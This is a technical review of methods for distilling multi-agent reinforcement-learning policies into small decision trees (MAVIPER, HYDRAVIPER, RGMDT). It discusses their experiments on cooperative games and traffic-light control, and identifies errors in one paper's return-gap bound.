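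MAVIPER ran for up to 100 rounds of 50 rollouts and stopped early if it was no longer improving. It was compared with IVIPER and two other baselines, an imitation tree and fitted Q-iteration. The imitation tree is plain behavioural cloning with CART. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a regression tree to estimate Q, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate rather than copying the expert. This version sorted each number in the observation into one of ten bins, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that better bins might have improved it. Fitted Q-iteration did so badly in most tests that beating it means little, so the imitation tree is the more informative comparison.

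### One tree among experts

At depth six, a single MAVIPER tree playing beside expert teammates had an individual performance ratio above 0.75 in every game. IVIPER did too, except as the adversary in physical deception. That exception is probably weak evidence of a difference between the algorithms. Milani and colleagues point out that the two methods are the same when a team has only one member, as the adversary's does, and IVIPER had 50 rounds in this game while MAVIPER had up to 100.

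In physical deception, individual defenders from MAVIPER and IVIPER beat both baselines at every tree depth. For the adversary, the imitation tree did about as well as either method, which suggests that even a simple method can achieve most of the performance possible with a small adversary tree. In cooperative navigation, all the methods had similar individual ratios.

The clearest individual difference was in predator-prey at depth two, where only MAVIPER came close to expert performance. Milani and colleagues report this for the predators in one version of the paper and for the prey in another. In each version, the other side did about equally well under all methods. At depths four and six, MAVIPER and IVIPER performed equally well, and both outperformed the baselines.

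### When the whole team switches to trees

When all three agents in cooperative navigation used trees, MAVIPER's teams did significantly better than every other method's at all three depths, although its individual trees had done no better. IVIPER beat the imitation tree only at depth two, and its extra rollouts and weights brought no clear benefit at depths four and six. These results are the paper's best evidence that good individual copies can make a mediocre team, and that training the trees together helps.

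In physical deception, MAVIPER's defenders were also ahead at every depth, by a large margin. At depth four, they covered both targets in 76% of episodes against the neural adversary. IVIPER's defenders did so in 32%, the imitation trees in 26% and the neural defenders in 90%. These scores give joint performance ratios of 0.84 for MAVIPER, 0.36 for IVIPER and 0.29 for the imitation trees. Defenders made with fitted Q-iteration almost never succeeded together but had some success individually.

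MAVIPER's results are weaker in predator-prey. Both methods beat the baselines, but MAVIPER was significantly better than IVIPER in only two of the six combinations of side and depth (prey at depth two and predators at depth four). Even at depth four, its predators touched the neural prey only 1.37 times per episode, compared with 2.54 for the neural predators, a joint ratio of 0.54. IVIPER's predators made 0.88 touches, a ratio of 0.35. The prey lost much less performance. Neural predators touched MAVIPER's prey 2.78 times and IVIPER's 3.36 times, compared with 2.54 for neural prey. This is unsurprising, since the prey depend much less on coordination.

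How the methods rank also depends on the score used. MAVIPER's defenders had the highest success rate at every depth. They also earned the highest reward at depths two and four, but at depth six MAVIPER, IVIPER and the imitation trees earned about the same. When only one defender was a tree, the imitation tree earned the highest reward at depth six.

How the game calculates rewards helps explain the disagreement. According to the Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, the documentation for a current version of the game, defenders get more reward when the nearest of them is close to the real target and less when the adversary is close to it. A team with both defenders at the real target does well on the first part while leaving the other target uncovered. Whether it loses reward on the second part depends on how well the adversary plays. Success rate is the better measure of coordination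 here, but the experts weren't trained to maximise it.

### Other opponents

A team of trees may do well against one opponent and fail against another. Milani and colleagues therefore played the depth-four teams against five kinds of opponents: neural policies and trees from each of the four methods. The table gives each team's average over the five, measured as success rate for defenders and adversaries and as touches per episode for predators and prey.

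| Team | Neural | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Imitation tree | Fitted Q-iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Adversary (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Predators (higher is better) | 3.90 | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| Prey (lower is better) | 1.11 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 2.40 |

The paper's summary table lists 1.11 for the fitted Q-iteration prey, but the detailed results average 2.40. The 1.11 is the neural prey's result, apparently copied from the wrong column.

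The defenders' success rate hardly changed with the adversary, staying between 76% and 79% for MAVIPER and between 32% and 34% for IVIPER. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well the defenders work together than of their robustness to unfamiliar opponents. The tree adversaries all did worse than one might expect from guessing. None reached the real target in more than half of the episodes, while the neural adversary reached it in up to 77%. Milani and colleagues suggest that a tree may need to be more complex to pick up the clues in the defenders' behaviour.

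In predator-prey, results depended heavily on the opponent. MAVIPER's predators were the best tree predators against every kind of prey. Its prey were the best tree prey against neural, MAVIPER and IVIPER predators, but not against the two weaker kinds of predator. Predators from fitted Q-iteration touched MAVIPER's prey 0.46 times per episode and the other tree prey between 0.18 and 0.30 times. The standard deviations in the paper match the spread across the five opponents, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

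Milani and colleagues also tested how much a new opponent could exploit each team in physical deception. They froze the team, trained a fresh neural opponent against it with MADDPG, and measured how much better this opponent did than the original one. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three tree depths. Among the adversaries, the imitation tree was the hardest to exploit. The results depend on how well the new opponent was trained. Because the measure counts improvement rather than the final score, a team that was already losing badly could also look hard to exploit.

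### Which changes helped

Milani and colleagues removed one change at a time to find out where MAVIPER's advantage came from. One variant grew the trees without predicting what the other trees would do. The other variant kept the predictions but used IVIPER's resampling weights. Both did worse than the full algorithm, mainly in the joint ratio, so both changes seem to help.

They ran this comparison only on the defenders in physical deception at depth four, where MAVIPER does especially well. They also didn't test two other changes MAVIPER makes to IVIPER, which are collecting data from rollouts in which all the students act together and selecting a whole team at the end. A version of IVIPER with only these two changes would be much simpler than MAVIPER, and it could show how much of the improvement depends on the provisional trees.

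### What the defenders look at

Milani and colleagues calculated the importance of each feature, which summarises how much a tree relies on it to choose actions. They found that MAVIPER's defenders most often divided the targets between them, with defender 1 relying mainly on the position of target 2 and defender 2 on the position of target 1. IVIPER's defenders, in contrast, both relied mainly on the real target's position.

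This strategy is sensible because if each defender goes to its own target, whichever one is real, the team covers both and the adversary learns very little from the defenders' movements. The real target's relative position is a separate entry in the defenders' observations, and IVIPER's trees rely on it. This helps a single defender when its teammate is an expert that covers the other target, but when both defenders use the entry in the same way, they end up in the same place.

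An engineer can see from a 33% success rate that the defenders are failing, but not whether they are too slow, confused by the adversary, or guarding the same target. The feature importances suggest that they are guarding the same target, which might be remedied by making each defender responsible for one target. The IVIPER defenders' shared focus on the real target also seems to help the adversary. At depth four, the neural adversary reached that target in 77% of episodes against IVIPER's defenders, 71% against MAVIPER's and 62% against the neural defenders. The six-point difference between the two tree teams is small, however, compared with the 44-point difference in how often they covered both targets.

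Feature importance is only a summary. A tree that relies on target 2 could send its agent towards it or away from it, and a reader has to follow the tests to the leaves to find out which. This is easy at depth two, where three agents have at most nine tests between them, but they can have up to 45 at depth four and 189 at depth six. The reader also has to work out how the trees' choices combine.

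Milani and colleagues limited the depth to six because people generally consider small trees interpretable, but they did not ask anyone to read the trees or predict what a team would do, and they did not report fidelity. The joint scores show that MAVIPER's teams often work better together, but not whether this is because the filter makes more of the agents match their experts at the same time, as intended, or because the trees coordinate in a different way.

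## Cheaper coordination and traffic lights: HYDRAVIPER

MAVIPER coordinates a team largely while it grows the trees, and it is slow because it builds many provisional trees along the way. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, by Chen and colleagues, presents HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the team earlier, when it selects the situations to train on. It then fits each tree separately with ordinary CART. In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER took roughly a hundredth of the time to produce teams about as good as MAVIPER's.

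### One dataset for the team

Like MAVIPER, HYDRAVIPER collects rollouts in which all the students act together, labels each situation with the experts' actions, and chooses between whole teams at the end. The main difference is the resampling weight. IVIPER and MAVIPER compute a separate weight for each agent and draw a separate training set for each. HYDRAVIPER computes one weight for the team:

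w(x) = Q̄(x, a*) − minₐ Q̄(x, a)

Here Q̄ is the average of the team members' Q functions, a* is the list of actions their experts choose in x, and a ranges over every combination of actions the team could take. Any opponents follow their experts. The weight is the value of the experts' joint action, which the method assumes is the best, minus the value of the worst joint action. HYDRAVIPER samples one training set with probabilities proportional to these weights. Every tree learns from that set, using only its own agent's observations and expert actions.

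In the doorway example, the worst combination is for both robots to step forward and collide, so the weight is 10, compared with 5 in MAVIPER and 0 in IVIPER.

Sharing the weight has a drawback. Suppose two robots meet at the doorway while a third is alone in another room. This situation appears as often in the third robot's training data as in the other two's, so the third robot's tree may use a leaf on it, even though nothing that robot does in the situation matters.

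The weights also don't affect how mistakes are distributed across the trees. In the two-target example, the experts' joint action is worth 1 and the worst joint action 0 in all four situations, so the weights are equal. Agent 2's tree can still break its tie the wrong way, and HYDRAVIPER returns pair one only if some round happens to produce it and the final comparison picks it.

### Fewer rollouts in training

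Simulated traffic is slow to run, so the number of rollouts matters. IVIPER and MAVIPER use the same number of rollouts in every round. Chen and colleagues object that the early students perform poorly and visit situations that the final students may never reach.

HYDRAVIPER starts with a fixed number of rollouts by the experts. It then counts the situations in its collection whose weight is at or below a small threshold, where the team's actions hardly matter. These situations will never become useful, because their weights depend only on the experts' value functions, which don't change. The algorithm collects enough new rollouts to replace them, up to a maximum per round, and stops collecting when it has used its total budget.

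For example, 50 rollouts of 25 steps give 1,250 situations. If 300 of them (24%) fall below the threshold, the second round has 300/25 = 12 rollouts. If the share stays at 24%, the third round has 15 and the fourth has 19. The number rises because the pseudocode counts all the situations collected so far, which gives the later, better students more of the budget. A budget of 500 rollouts would run out in round 15, and the remaining 85 of the 100 rounds would fit new trees to fresh draws from the same data.

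### Choosing among a hundred teams

After 100 rounds there are 100 candidate teams, and testing them all equally would waste rollouts on the obviously bad ones. Chen and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each team first gets a few rollouts. Every further rollout then goes to the team with the highest value of

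average return + √(c ln B / n)

where B is the total number of rollouts for testing, n is the number this team has had so far, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for teams that have had little testing. With B = 5,000 and c = 4, a team that averages −5.8 after 100 rollouts scores −5.8 + 0.58 = −5.22. A team that averages −6.4 after 18 rollouts scores −6.4 + 1.38 = −5.02, so it goes next.

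This rule's theoretical guarantee requires c to be about 220 in cooperative navigation. The bonus after 18 rollouts would then be about 10, much larger than the differences between teams. Chen and colleagues instead used 4, the best of the values they tried. The best value was 2 in physical deception and 16 on one of the traffic corridors, so c needs some tuning. The guarantee also limits the reward lost during testing, which is not quite the right goal, because a bad rollout in a simulator only wastes time.

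The main traffic experiments, which used B = 1,000, can't have followed the published rule exactly as written if all 100 teams were candidates. The rule gives each team 2 ln B initial rollouts, rounded up. With B = 1,000, that is 14 each, or 1,400 in total, which exceeds the budget. With B = 1,500, the initial rollouts use up the whole budget. With B = 5,000, they take 18 each, or 1,800 in total, and leave 3,200 for the promising teams.

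### Splitting large teams

Finding the worst joint action means checking every combination of the agents' actions, and each extra agent multiplies the number of combinations. One of the traffic corridors has seven junctions and 1,944 combinations. Chen and colleagues split its agents into two groups, the larger of which had 72 combinations. The other must have had 1,944 / 72 = 27, so the critic had to evaluate 72 + 27 = 99 combinations per situation.

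The split should keep together agents that strongly affect each other. Chen and colleagues represented the agents as a network and used METIS, a standard program that cuts a network into parts of similar size while breaking the weakest links. They tried links based on the road map and links based on the experts' Q functions. The Q-function links measured how much one agent's worst action would reduce another agent's value, averaged over both directions.

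Splitting by road map reduced the total running time by 47%, from 11,264 to 6,026 seconds, with little change in performance. Splitting by Q-based links took about the same time and did slightly better on queues, and it grouped some junctions that are not neighbours. Results from random splits varied widely. Another clustering method, k-means, doesn't balance group sizes. In one run it put six junctions in one group and one in the other, and on average it saved only 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that splitting by road map saved only 20% with a tenth of the rollouts.

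Splitting the agents into groups brings back some of IVIPER's weakness. The pseudocode tests each group's candidate trees alongside the other group's experts, so it never checks whether the two chosen groups of trees work well together. However, the training rollouts still include both groups' mistakes.

### Two games and two roads

Chen and colleagues tested HYDRAVIPER on cooperative navigation and physical deception, both with MADDPG experts, and on traffic-light control in two simulated road corridors. The Cologne corridor has three junctions and morning rush-hour traffic, while the Ingolstadt corridor has seven junctions and afternoon traffic. Every 20 seconds, the agent at each junction chooses which lanes get a green light. An episode lasts 125 steps, or about 42 minutes, and the score is the total length of the queues.

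Both corridors come from RESCO, a benchmark for traffic-signal control. The experts were networks trained with MPLight, one of the benchmark's standard algorithms. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) still uses RESCO's version of MPLight as a baseline on Ingolstadt traffic.

All trees had a maximum depth of four, and each method ran ten times. The full budget was 5,000 training and 5,000 validation rollouts in the games, and 1,000 of each in the traffic-light tasks. The low budget was 500 training and 1,500 validation rollouts in the games, and 100 of each in the traffic-light tasks. The table shows means with 95% confidence intervals. Higher values are better only in physical deception.

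| Method | Navigation (penalty) | Deception (defenders' reward) | Cologne (queue) | Ingolstadt (queue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural experts | 122.7 ± 1.7 | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 1.1 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 144.5 ± 2.7 | 7.72 ± 0.53 | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 |
| HYDRAVIPER, low budget | 144.8 ± 2.1 | 7.12 ± 0.84 | 18.8 ± 3.7 | 21.9 ± 1.6 |
| MAVIPER | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 24.3 ± 2.5 |
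| IVIPER | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 21.5 ± 2.1 |
| Imitation tree | 221.2 ± 8.6 | 6.27 ± 0.43 | 137.7 ± 0.6 | 169.4 ± 5.3 |

In cooperative navigation, every tree method did much worse than the experts. HYDRAVIPER's penalty was 18% higher than theirs, IVIPER's was 31% higher and the imitation tree's was 80% higher. HYDRAVIPER and MAVIPER performed almost the same, so growing the trees together does not seem necessary for good coordination in this game.

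The results for physical deception are less clear, since the intervals for HYDRAVIPER, MAVIPER and IVIPER all overlap. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues report only reward. In the experiments of Milani and colleagues, MAVIPER's advantage was much clearer in how often its defenders covered both targets than in their reward. Reward alone doesn't show whether HYDRAVIPER's defenders learned to divide the targets between them.

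### What coordination costs in computing time

The next table gives the average running time of each method in seconds. It covers distillation only, not the training of the experts.

| Method | Navigation | Deception | Cologne | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRAVIPER | 206 | 1,174 | 13,652 | 11,264 |
| HYDRAVIPER, low budget | 181 | 388 | 1,865 | 6,462 |
| MAVIPER | 21,189 | 11,782 | 37,504 | 58,676 |
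| IVIPER | 2,445 | 2,017 | 33,841 | 75,928 |

In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER took almost six hours to train and HYDRAVIPER took less than four minutes. The difference was smaller in traffic-light control, where the simulator is slow, but HYDRAVIPER still took less than half as long as either of the other methods. Shorter training helps an engineer who wants to inspect the trees, change something and train them again. On Ingolstadt, training takes about 16 hours with MAVIPER and under two hours with HYDRAVIPER on the low budget.

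IVIPER is the simplest of the three but was the slowest on Ingolstadt, possibly because it collects separate rollouts for each agent. On this corridor, that means seven sets per round, whereas HYDRAVIPER collects one shared set. This difference appears in the pseudocode in Chen (2025), *Rethinking the Design of Human-Centric AI Systems for Deployment in Transportation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

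A smaller budget did not hurt HYDRAVIPER much. In cooperative navigation, its penalty hardly changed on the low budget, while MAVIPER's rose to 153.7 and IVIPER's to 168.3. In physical deception, when Chen and colleagues cut only the training rollouts to a tenth, HYDRAVIPER's reward fell slightly to 7.58, while MAVIPER's fell to 6.30. But when they also cut the validation rollouts, MAVIPER's reward rose to 7.36, ahead of HYDRAVIPER's 7.12. Fewer validation rollouts should not help, so differences of this size in physical deception may well be noise.

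### Traffic lights

In the traffic-light task, the imitation tree failed, with queues about seven times as long as the experts'. It learned only from the experts' rollouts, which presumably contained few traffic jams to clear.

MAVIPER, the more coordinated of the two older methods, had longer queues than IVIPER on both corridors. The intervals overlap, so neither result is conclusive on its own. But Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of training and validation budgets on each corridor, and MAVIPER's average was worse than IVIPER's in nine of the twelve comparisons.

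Chen and colleagues report that MAVIPER fails to coordinate the junctions, but they do not explain why. The filter is one possible cause, because it drops situations that several trees are likely to get wrong. At a junction, the right choice usually shortens the local queue even if two other junctions get theirs wrong, so the filter may discard useful examples. However, it should drop fewer situations in smaller teams, and MAVIPER also did badly on the three-junction corridor, so either the trees there were much less accurate or something else went wrong too.

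HYDRAVIPER had the shortest average queues on both corridors. Chen and colleagues show a tree it produced for a junction in Ingolstadt in a low-budget run. Each test compares the number of vehicles waiting to make a particular movement, such as a left turn, with a threshold. The top test is for vehicles waiting on the side street. If there are few, the rest of the tree mostly manages north-south traffic on the main road. Otherwise, it mostly manages vehicles turning out of the side street.

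The tree has ten tests and eleven leaves. Chen simplified it by replacing any branch whose leaves all chose the same action with a single leaf, which shortens the tree without changing its behaviour. Chen points out that the tree has fewer actions to choose from as traffic gets heavier. A traffic engineer could quickly check this sort of logic for one junction, but the whole corridor has seven trees with up to 15 tests each. Nobody has tested whether engineers find the trees helpful. Chen says traffic engineers rarely use decision trees and prefer formats they know.

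### Why a tree might beat its expert

On Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced queues 14% shorter than those of the network they copied, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. With half as many training rollouts, the queues were 20% shorter. On Cologne, the trees' queues were also shorter on average, but the intervals overlap.

Chen and colleagues report this result without explaining it, as does Chen's thesis, so the explanations below are conjecture. The result is puzzling because every label in the training set is an action the expert chose, which leaves the trees no examples of better actions to learn from.

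The MPLight expert may simply have been weak. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) compared MPLight with IDQN, which trains a separate network for each junction. At the end of training on the Ingolstadt corridor, average travel time was 101.0 ± 62.4 with MPLight and 72.6 ± 1.0 with IDQN. On the Cologne corridor, MPLight did much better than IDQN. This fits HYDRAVIPER's results, where the trees clearly beat the expert only on Ingolstadt. A luckier MPLight training run might therefore have produced an expert that the trees could not beat.

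A small tree can outperform an erratic expert network by leaving out its less common choices. Suppose the network gives the main road a green light in 80% of the situations that reach a leaf and makes a poor choice in the other 20%. The leaf can hold only one action, so CART picks the majority choice and the tree avoids the poor ones. If the 20% were good exceptions, leaving them out would make the tree worse than the network.

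Removing randomness can have a similar effect, as Dmitruka and Freivalds suggested for their power grid tree. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) shows that always taking a network's most probable action can improve or worsen its performance, because the most probable action is not always the most valuable. This explanation probably applies less to MPLight, which learns the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest value.

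Selection may also have helped HYDRAVIPER, which produces 100 teams and keeps the one that does best in validation. The paper describes no such selection for the expert. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023), all RESCO scenarios fix in advance when each vehicle appears and which route it takes. The final test may therefore have used nearly the same traffic as the validation rollouts. If so, the chosen team could be particularly well suited to the traffic of that one afternoon in Ingolstadt.

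Cutting the validation rollouts from 1,000 to 100, about one per team, raised HYDRAVIPER's queues only from 19.8 to 20.3. This is some evidence against selection as the main cause of its advantage over the expert, although one rollout per team might be enough if the traffic is always the same. IVIPER also beat the expert at one budget, with queues of 20.1 ± 1.0, so the advantage does not depend entirely on HYDRAVIPER's shared weights.

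A fairer comparison would save 100 versions of the MPLight network during training, choose the best in the same way as the trees, and test both on traffic not used to train or select either. If the trees still did better, selection could not be the reason. Until someone tries this, the Ingolstadt result is stronger evidence that small trees can replace this particular network than that trees are better at controlling traffic.

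### Which parts of HYDRAVIPER help

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. When they replaced the team weight with IVIPER's separate weights, performance fell in all four environments and at both budgets. The drop was clearest in cooperative navigation and harder to see elsewhere because of random variation.

This comparison is close to an experiment that Milani and colleagues did not run. HYDRAVIPER with IVIPER's weights is roughly IVIPER plus team rollouts and the selection of whole teams. It did worse than the full algorithm, so the choice of weights also contributes to HYDRAVIPER's performance.

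The evidence for the two budget rules is less consistent. According to the conference paper, either the adaptive training rollouts or the bandit rule alone generally improves the result, except in cooperative navigation on the low budget, where using only one of them made it worse. Chen's thesis, which discusses all four environments, concludes that both are necessary in most cases. In both accounts, the main benefit is more stable results across runs, especially with few rollouts.

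### Four levels or five

Chen and colleagues varied the maximum depth from two to five, using the low budget. In cooperative navigation, depth four did better than depths two and three. This is expected, because a good policy must account for three landmarks and two teammates, and a tree of depth three has at most seven tests. Depth four also did slightly better than depth five, both here and in the other three environments.

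They hypothesize that the low budget did not provide enough data to coordinate trees of depth five. That budget provides 12,500 situations in every environment (500 rollouts of 25 steps or 100 rollouts of 125 steps), or about 390 for each of a depth-five tree's 32 possible leaves. That seems like plenty for fitting one tree, so if the hypothesis is right, the data must include too few situations in which several trees' choices interact. Running depth five on the full budget would test this, but the paper reports the depth comparison only for the low budget.

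A deeper tree can represent everything a shallower one can, so the result depends on how the trees were trained and is not a limit on what larger trees can do. It is still convenient for anyone reading the trees, because going from depth four to depth five would have doubled the maximum number of leaves per agent, from 16 to 32, without improving the team's performance.

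## Limiting the return lost for a given number of leaves: RGMDT

IVIPER, MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER give no limit on how much return a team loses when trees replace its networks. Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the first author of the HYDRAVIPER paper) try to provide one in *RGMDT*, short for return-gap-minimizing decision trees. The method compares the values of the available actions to decide which situations should share a leaf, and its tests can combine several features. The main idea behind the bound is sound, but the proof does not cover the trees the algorithm produces, which act only on their own agent's observation.

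### One action per leaf

A tree takes the same action in every situation that reaches a given leaf. It loses little return by doing so if one action is best, or nearly best, in all of those situations.

Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 10 and 2 in situation A, 9 and 3 in situation B, and 2 and 10 in situation C. If a leaf holds A and B, assigning it the first action loses nothing. If it holds A and C, either action loses 8 in one of the two situations.

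RGMDT treats these values as vectors and compares them by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It is 0.008 between A and B and 0.615 between A and C. The vectors' lengths don't affect the distance. This is useful because the values might be (1, 0.2) for a robot far from its target and (10, 2) for a closer one, but both robots should take the first action.

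Cosine distance also has the weakness that the clustering depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every value changes no decision, and a leaf containing both A and C would still lose 8 in one of them. But the vectors become (110, 102) and (102, 110), and the distance between them falls from 0.615 to 0.003.

In a team, an observation's vector has entries for the different combinations of teammates' observations, weighted by how likely each combination is.

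### From clusters to trees

RGMDT needs trained experts and a centralized critic. It then works through the team one agent at a time:

1. Draw a sample of situations from the replay buffer, the store of experience used in reinforcement learning.
2. Use the critic to calculate the agent's action-value vectors, assuming that each teammate follows its current tree, or its expert if it has no tree yet.
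3. Train a small neural network to give the same label to observations with similar vectors.
4. Find tests that separate the labels, and add one level to the agent's tree.
5. Move on to the next agent, and keep going round the team until every tree has its maximum number of leaves.

The network in step 3 only helps with training. Its loss function penalizes giving different labels to observations whose vectors are close neighbours. It also favours using all the labels about equally often. This could be a drawback because a rare but dangerous situation may need its own leaf. As printed, the formula multiplies each penalty by the cosine distance between the two vectors, so neighbours with identical vectors can have different labels without penalty. Multiplying by their similarity would make more sense, so this may be an error.

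In step 4, a support vector machine finds a test of the form w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … < p, where o₁, o₂, … are the features of the agent's observation. It separates two groups of observations with the boundary that has the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest observation on either side. The boundary can run at any angle, so one test can replace many single-feature tests.

The trees coordinate in step 2. In the two-target example, suppose agent 1's tree has no tests and always plays A. Agent 2 then earns 0 for A and 1 for B in all four situations, so a single leaf that plays B is always right, which gives pair one. The VIPER-based methods still label situation 4 with agent 2's expert action, A, even though that action is wrong when agent 1's tree plays A.

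This only works if the vector lists the values of agent 2's alternatives, and the paper defines the vector in three different ways. In the proof, it covers all joint actions. In the main text, the agent's own action is fixed at its expert's choice and only the teammates' actions vary. In the pseudocode, every agent's action is fixed. Two situations that need different actions could then have identical vectors, for example if going left earns 10 in one and going right earns 10 in the other. The pseudocode also doesn't specify how a leaf's label becomes an action.

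RGMDT never runs the trees to collect new data, so its sample may not include the situations that the trees' mistakes lead to. Chen and colleagues mention resampling as a future improvement.

### The bound and its proof

Chen and colleagues state that the return gap is at most of order

√(ε / (log₂(L + 1) − 1)) × n × Qmax

- ε is the average cosine distance between an observation's action-value vector and the average vector of its leaf.
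- L is the maximum number of leaves in each tree.
- n is the number of agents.
- Qmax is the length of the longest action-value vector.

"Of order" means the formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't give a number for a particular team. Return here means the average reward per step, not the total over an episode.

*RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) had already used nearly the same proof for agents that send each other short messages. The proof starts with a single agent. As in the theory behind VIPER, the return gap is the loss from the student's actions, averaged over the situations the student visits. In each leaf, the reference policy can take the best action for every situation, while the tree must choose one action for all of them. The loss is therefore the average of the best values minus the best average value. In the leaf with A and C, the best values are both 10, but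 the average vector is (6, 6), so the tree earns 6 on average and loses 4.

The next step splits each vector into a part along the leaf's average vector and a part at right angles to it:

(10, 2) = (6, 6) + (4, −4)

(2, 10) = (6, 6) + (−4, 4)

The parts of the vectors along the average cause no loss, because they all favour the same actions. The loss comes from the parts at right angles to the average and is at most their average length, which is 5.66 here. Each of these parts is short when the angle between its vector and the average is small, and its length is at most Qmax × √(2ε), with ε measured for that vector alone. Averaging over all the leaves gives a limit of order √ε × Qmax on the loss for one agent.

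For a team, the proof replaces the experts with trees one at a time. Each replacement increases the return lost by at most the same amount, which gives the factor n. The logarithm comes from a separate claim about the number of levels in the tree.

### Private information

Under the reference policy, each agent acts on the whole team's observations, but each RGMDT tree uses only its own agent's observation. The return gap therefore includes any return the team loses because agents can't see each other's observations, and ε does not measure that loss.

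A small game from *RGMComm* provides a counterexample. Agent 1 has two possible observations and two actions. Agent 2 has four possible observations but no choice of action. The team earns 39.1 on average if agent 1 sees both agents' observations, and 33.3 if it sees only its own. Suppose each agent's tree has a separate leaf for every observation. Each leaf then holds one vector, which is also the leaf's average, so ε and the bound are both 0, but the actual gap is 5.8.

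The bound in *RGMComm* avoids this problem because the agents broadcast their labels. With four labels, agent 1 would know exactly what agent 2 observes. The proof for RGMDT replaces observations with leaf labels in the same way and lets the team's joint action depend on all the agents' labels. The proof therefore applies to a team whose agents tell each other which leaf they have reached, but not to a team of separate trees.

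Even with shared labels, the bound weakens quickly as the team grows. If ε is 0.04, √ε is 0.2, and with five agents the bound equals Qmax before including the logarithm and the hidden constant, so it rules out very little. The constant can also grow with the number of possible combinations of teammates' observations, because the proof adds up a separate maximum for each combination.

### Three versions of the logarithm

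Chen and colleagues give three different formulas for how the bound depends on the number of leaves. The table shows the factor multiplying √ε in each.

| Place in the paper | Factor | 4 leaves | 64 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 1/√(log₂(L + 1) − 1) | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| End of the proof | 1/(log₂ L + 1) | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Evaluation section | √(log₂ L + 1) | 1.73 | 2.65 |

The version of the bound in the evaluation section gets worse as the tree grows, whereas the bound in the theorem improves. The evaluation version also puts n and Qmax under the square root.

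The proof derives none of these factors. It establishes a bound of √ε × Qmax for one round of growing the tree, then divides by the number of rounds without giving a reason. Chen and colleagues note that a very unbalanced tree can need L − 1 rounds, which they call the worst case, but dividing by that larger number would give such a tree the tightest bound.

The division cannot be right in general. Adding a test on a random, irrelevant number below each leaf of a tree doubles the number of leaves. Each new leaf holds the same mixture as the leaf it replaced, so neither ε nor the return changes, but the theorem's bound shrinks. After enough such tests, the bound would fall below the actual gap.

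Without the logarithm, the bound for agents that share labels is √ε × n × Qmax, as in *RGMComm*. More leaves can still help, because they allow more uniform groups and so a smaller ε. Chen and colleagues plotted ε and the return gap for trees with 8, 16 and 32 leaves, and both fell as the trees grew. This supports using ε as a training target but can't confirm the formula, since the constant is unknown.

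### Is cosine distance a metric?

Chen and colleagues also state a lemma that incorrectly calls cosine distance a metric. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector are 0.293 each, or 0.586 in total.

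In the appendix, they concede that the triangle inequality may not strictly hold and suggest the term "pseudometric" instead, but a pseudometric must also satisfy it. The lemma can be dropped without harming the theorem, because the proof uses only the angle between each vector and its leaf's average and never combines distances between three vectors. The angle itself would also work as a metric for directions; for example, 90 degrees is no more than 45 plus 45.

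### Chasing targets with two or four leaves

In the team experiments, two or three agents in a maze had to reach a target at the same moment without hitting obstacles or each other. They received the reward for completing the task only when they succeeded. The methods compared with RGMDT included MAVIPER and several that fit trees to recordings of the experts. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments three to five times with different random seeds.

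RGMDT was the only method to complete the task with two agents and two leaves per tree, and with three agents and four leaves per tree. With four or more leaves, it came close to the neural experts' reward.

This maze suits very small trees. An agent's observation contains no information about the target or its teammates, so its tree mainly has to map the agent's position to a direction. The most valuable target is in a corner, and two leaves may be enough to send an agent along one wall and then the other. Since the trees' return came close to the experts', limiting each tree to its own agent's observation seems to have reduced return only a little in this task. It could reduce return much more in a game that needs closer coordination, such as cooperative navigation.

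The next table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of RGMDT in a team task. Random forests, extra trees and gradient boosting combine the outputs of many trees, so they don't give a reader one small tree per agent.

| Version | Mean reward | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full RGMDT | 41.95 ± 3.08 | yes |
| Gradient boosting instead of weighted-sum tests | 37.76 ± 2.42 | yes |
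| Extra trees instead of weighted-sum tests | 36.79 ± 2.15 | yes |
| CART's single-feature tests | 26.16 ± 3.74 | no |
| No clustering | 23.85 ± 2.23 | no |
| Random forest instead of weighted-sum tests | 21.59 ± 3.81 | no |
| No growing conditioned on teammates' trees | 16.29 ± 4.72 | no |

Removing the conditional growing reduced the reward the most, by 61%. This is good evidence that each tree should take the other trees' actual choices into account, as the two-target example also suggests. The published table doesn't give the number of agents or leaves, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies.

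Restricting RGMDT to single-feature tests reduced its reward by 38%. MAVIPER and CART use only such tests, so part of RGMDT's lead over them probably comes from its weighted-sum tests, which allow more complicated boundaries with the same number of leaves. A version of MAVIPER with weighted-sum tests would make the comparison fairer.

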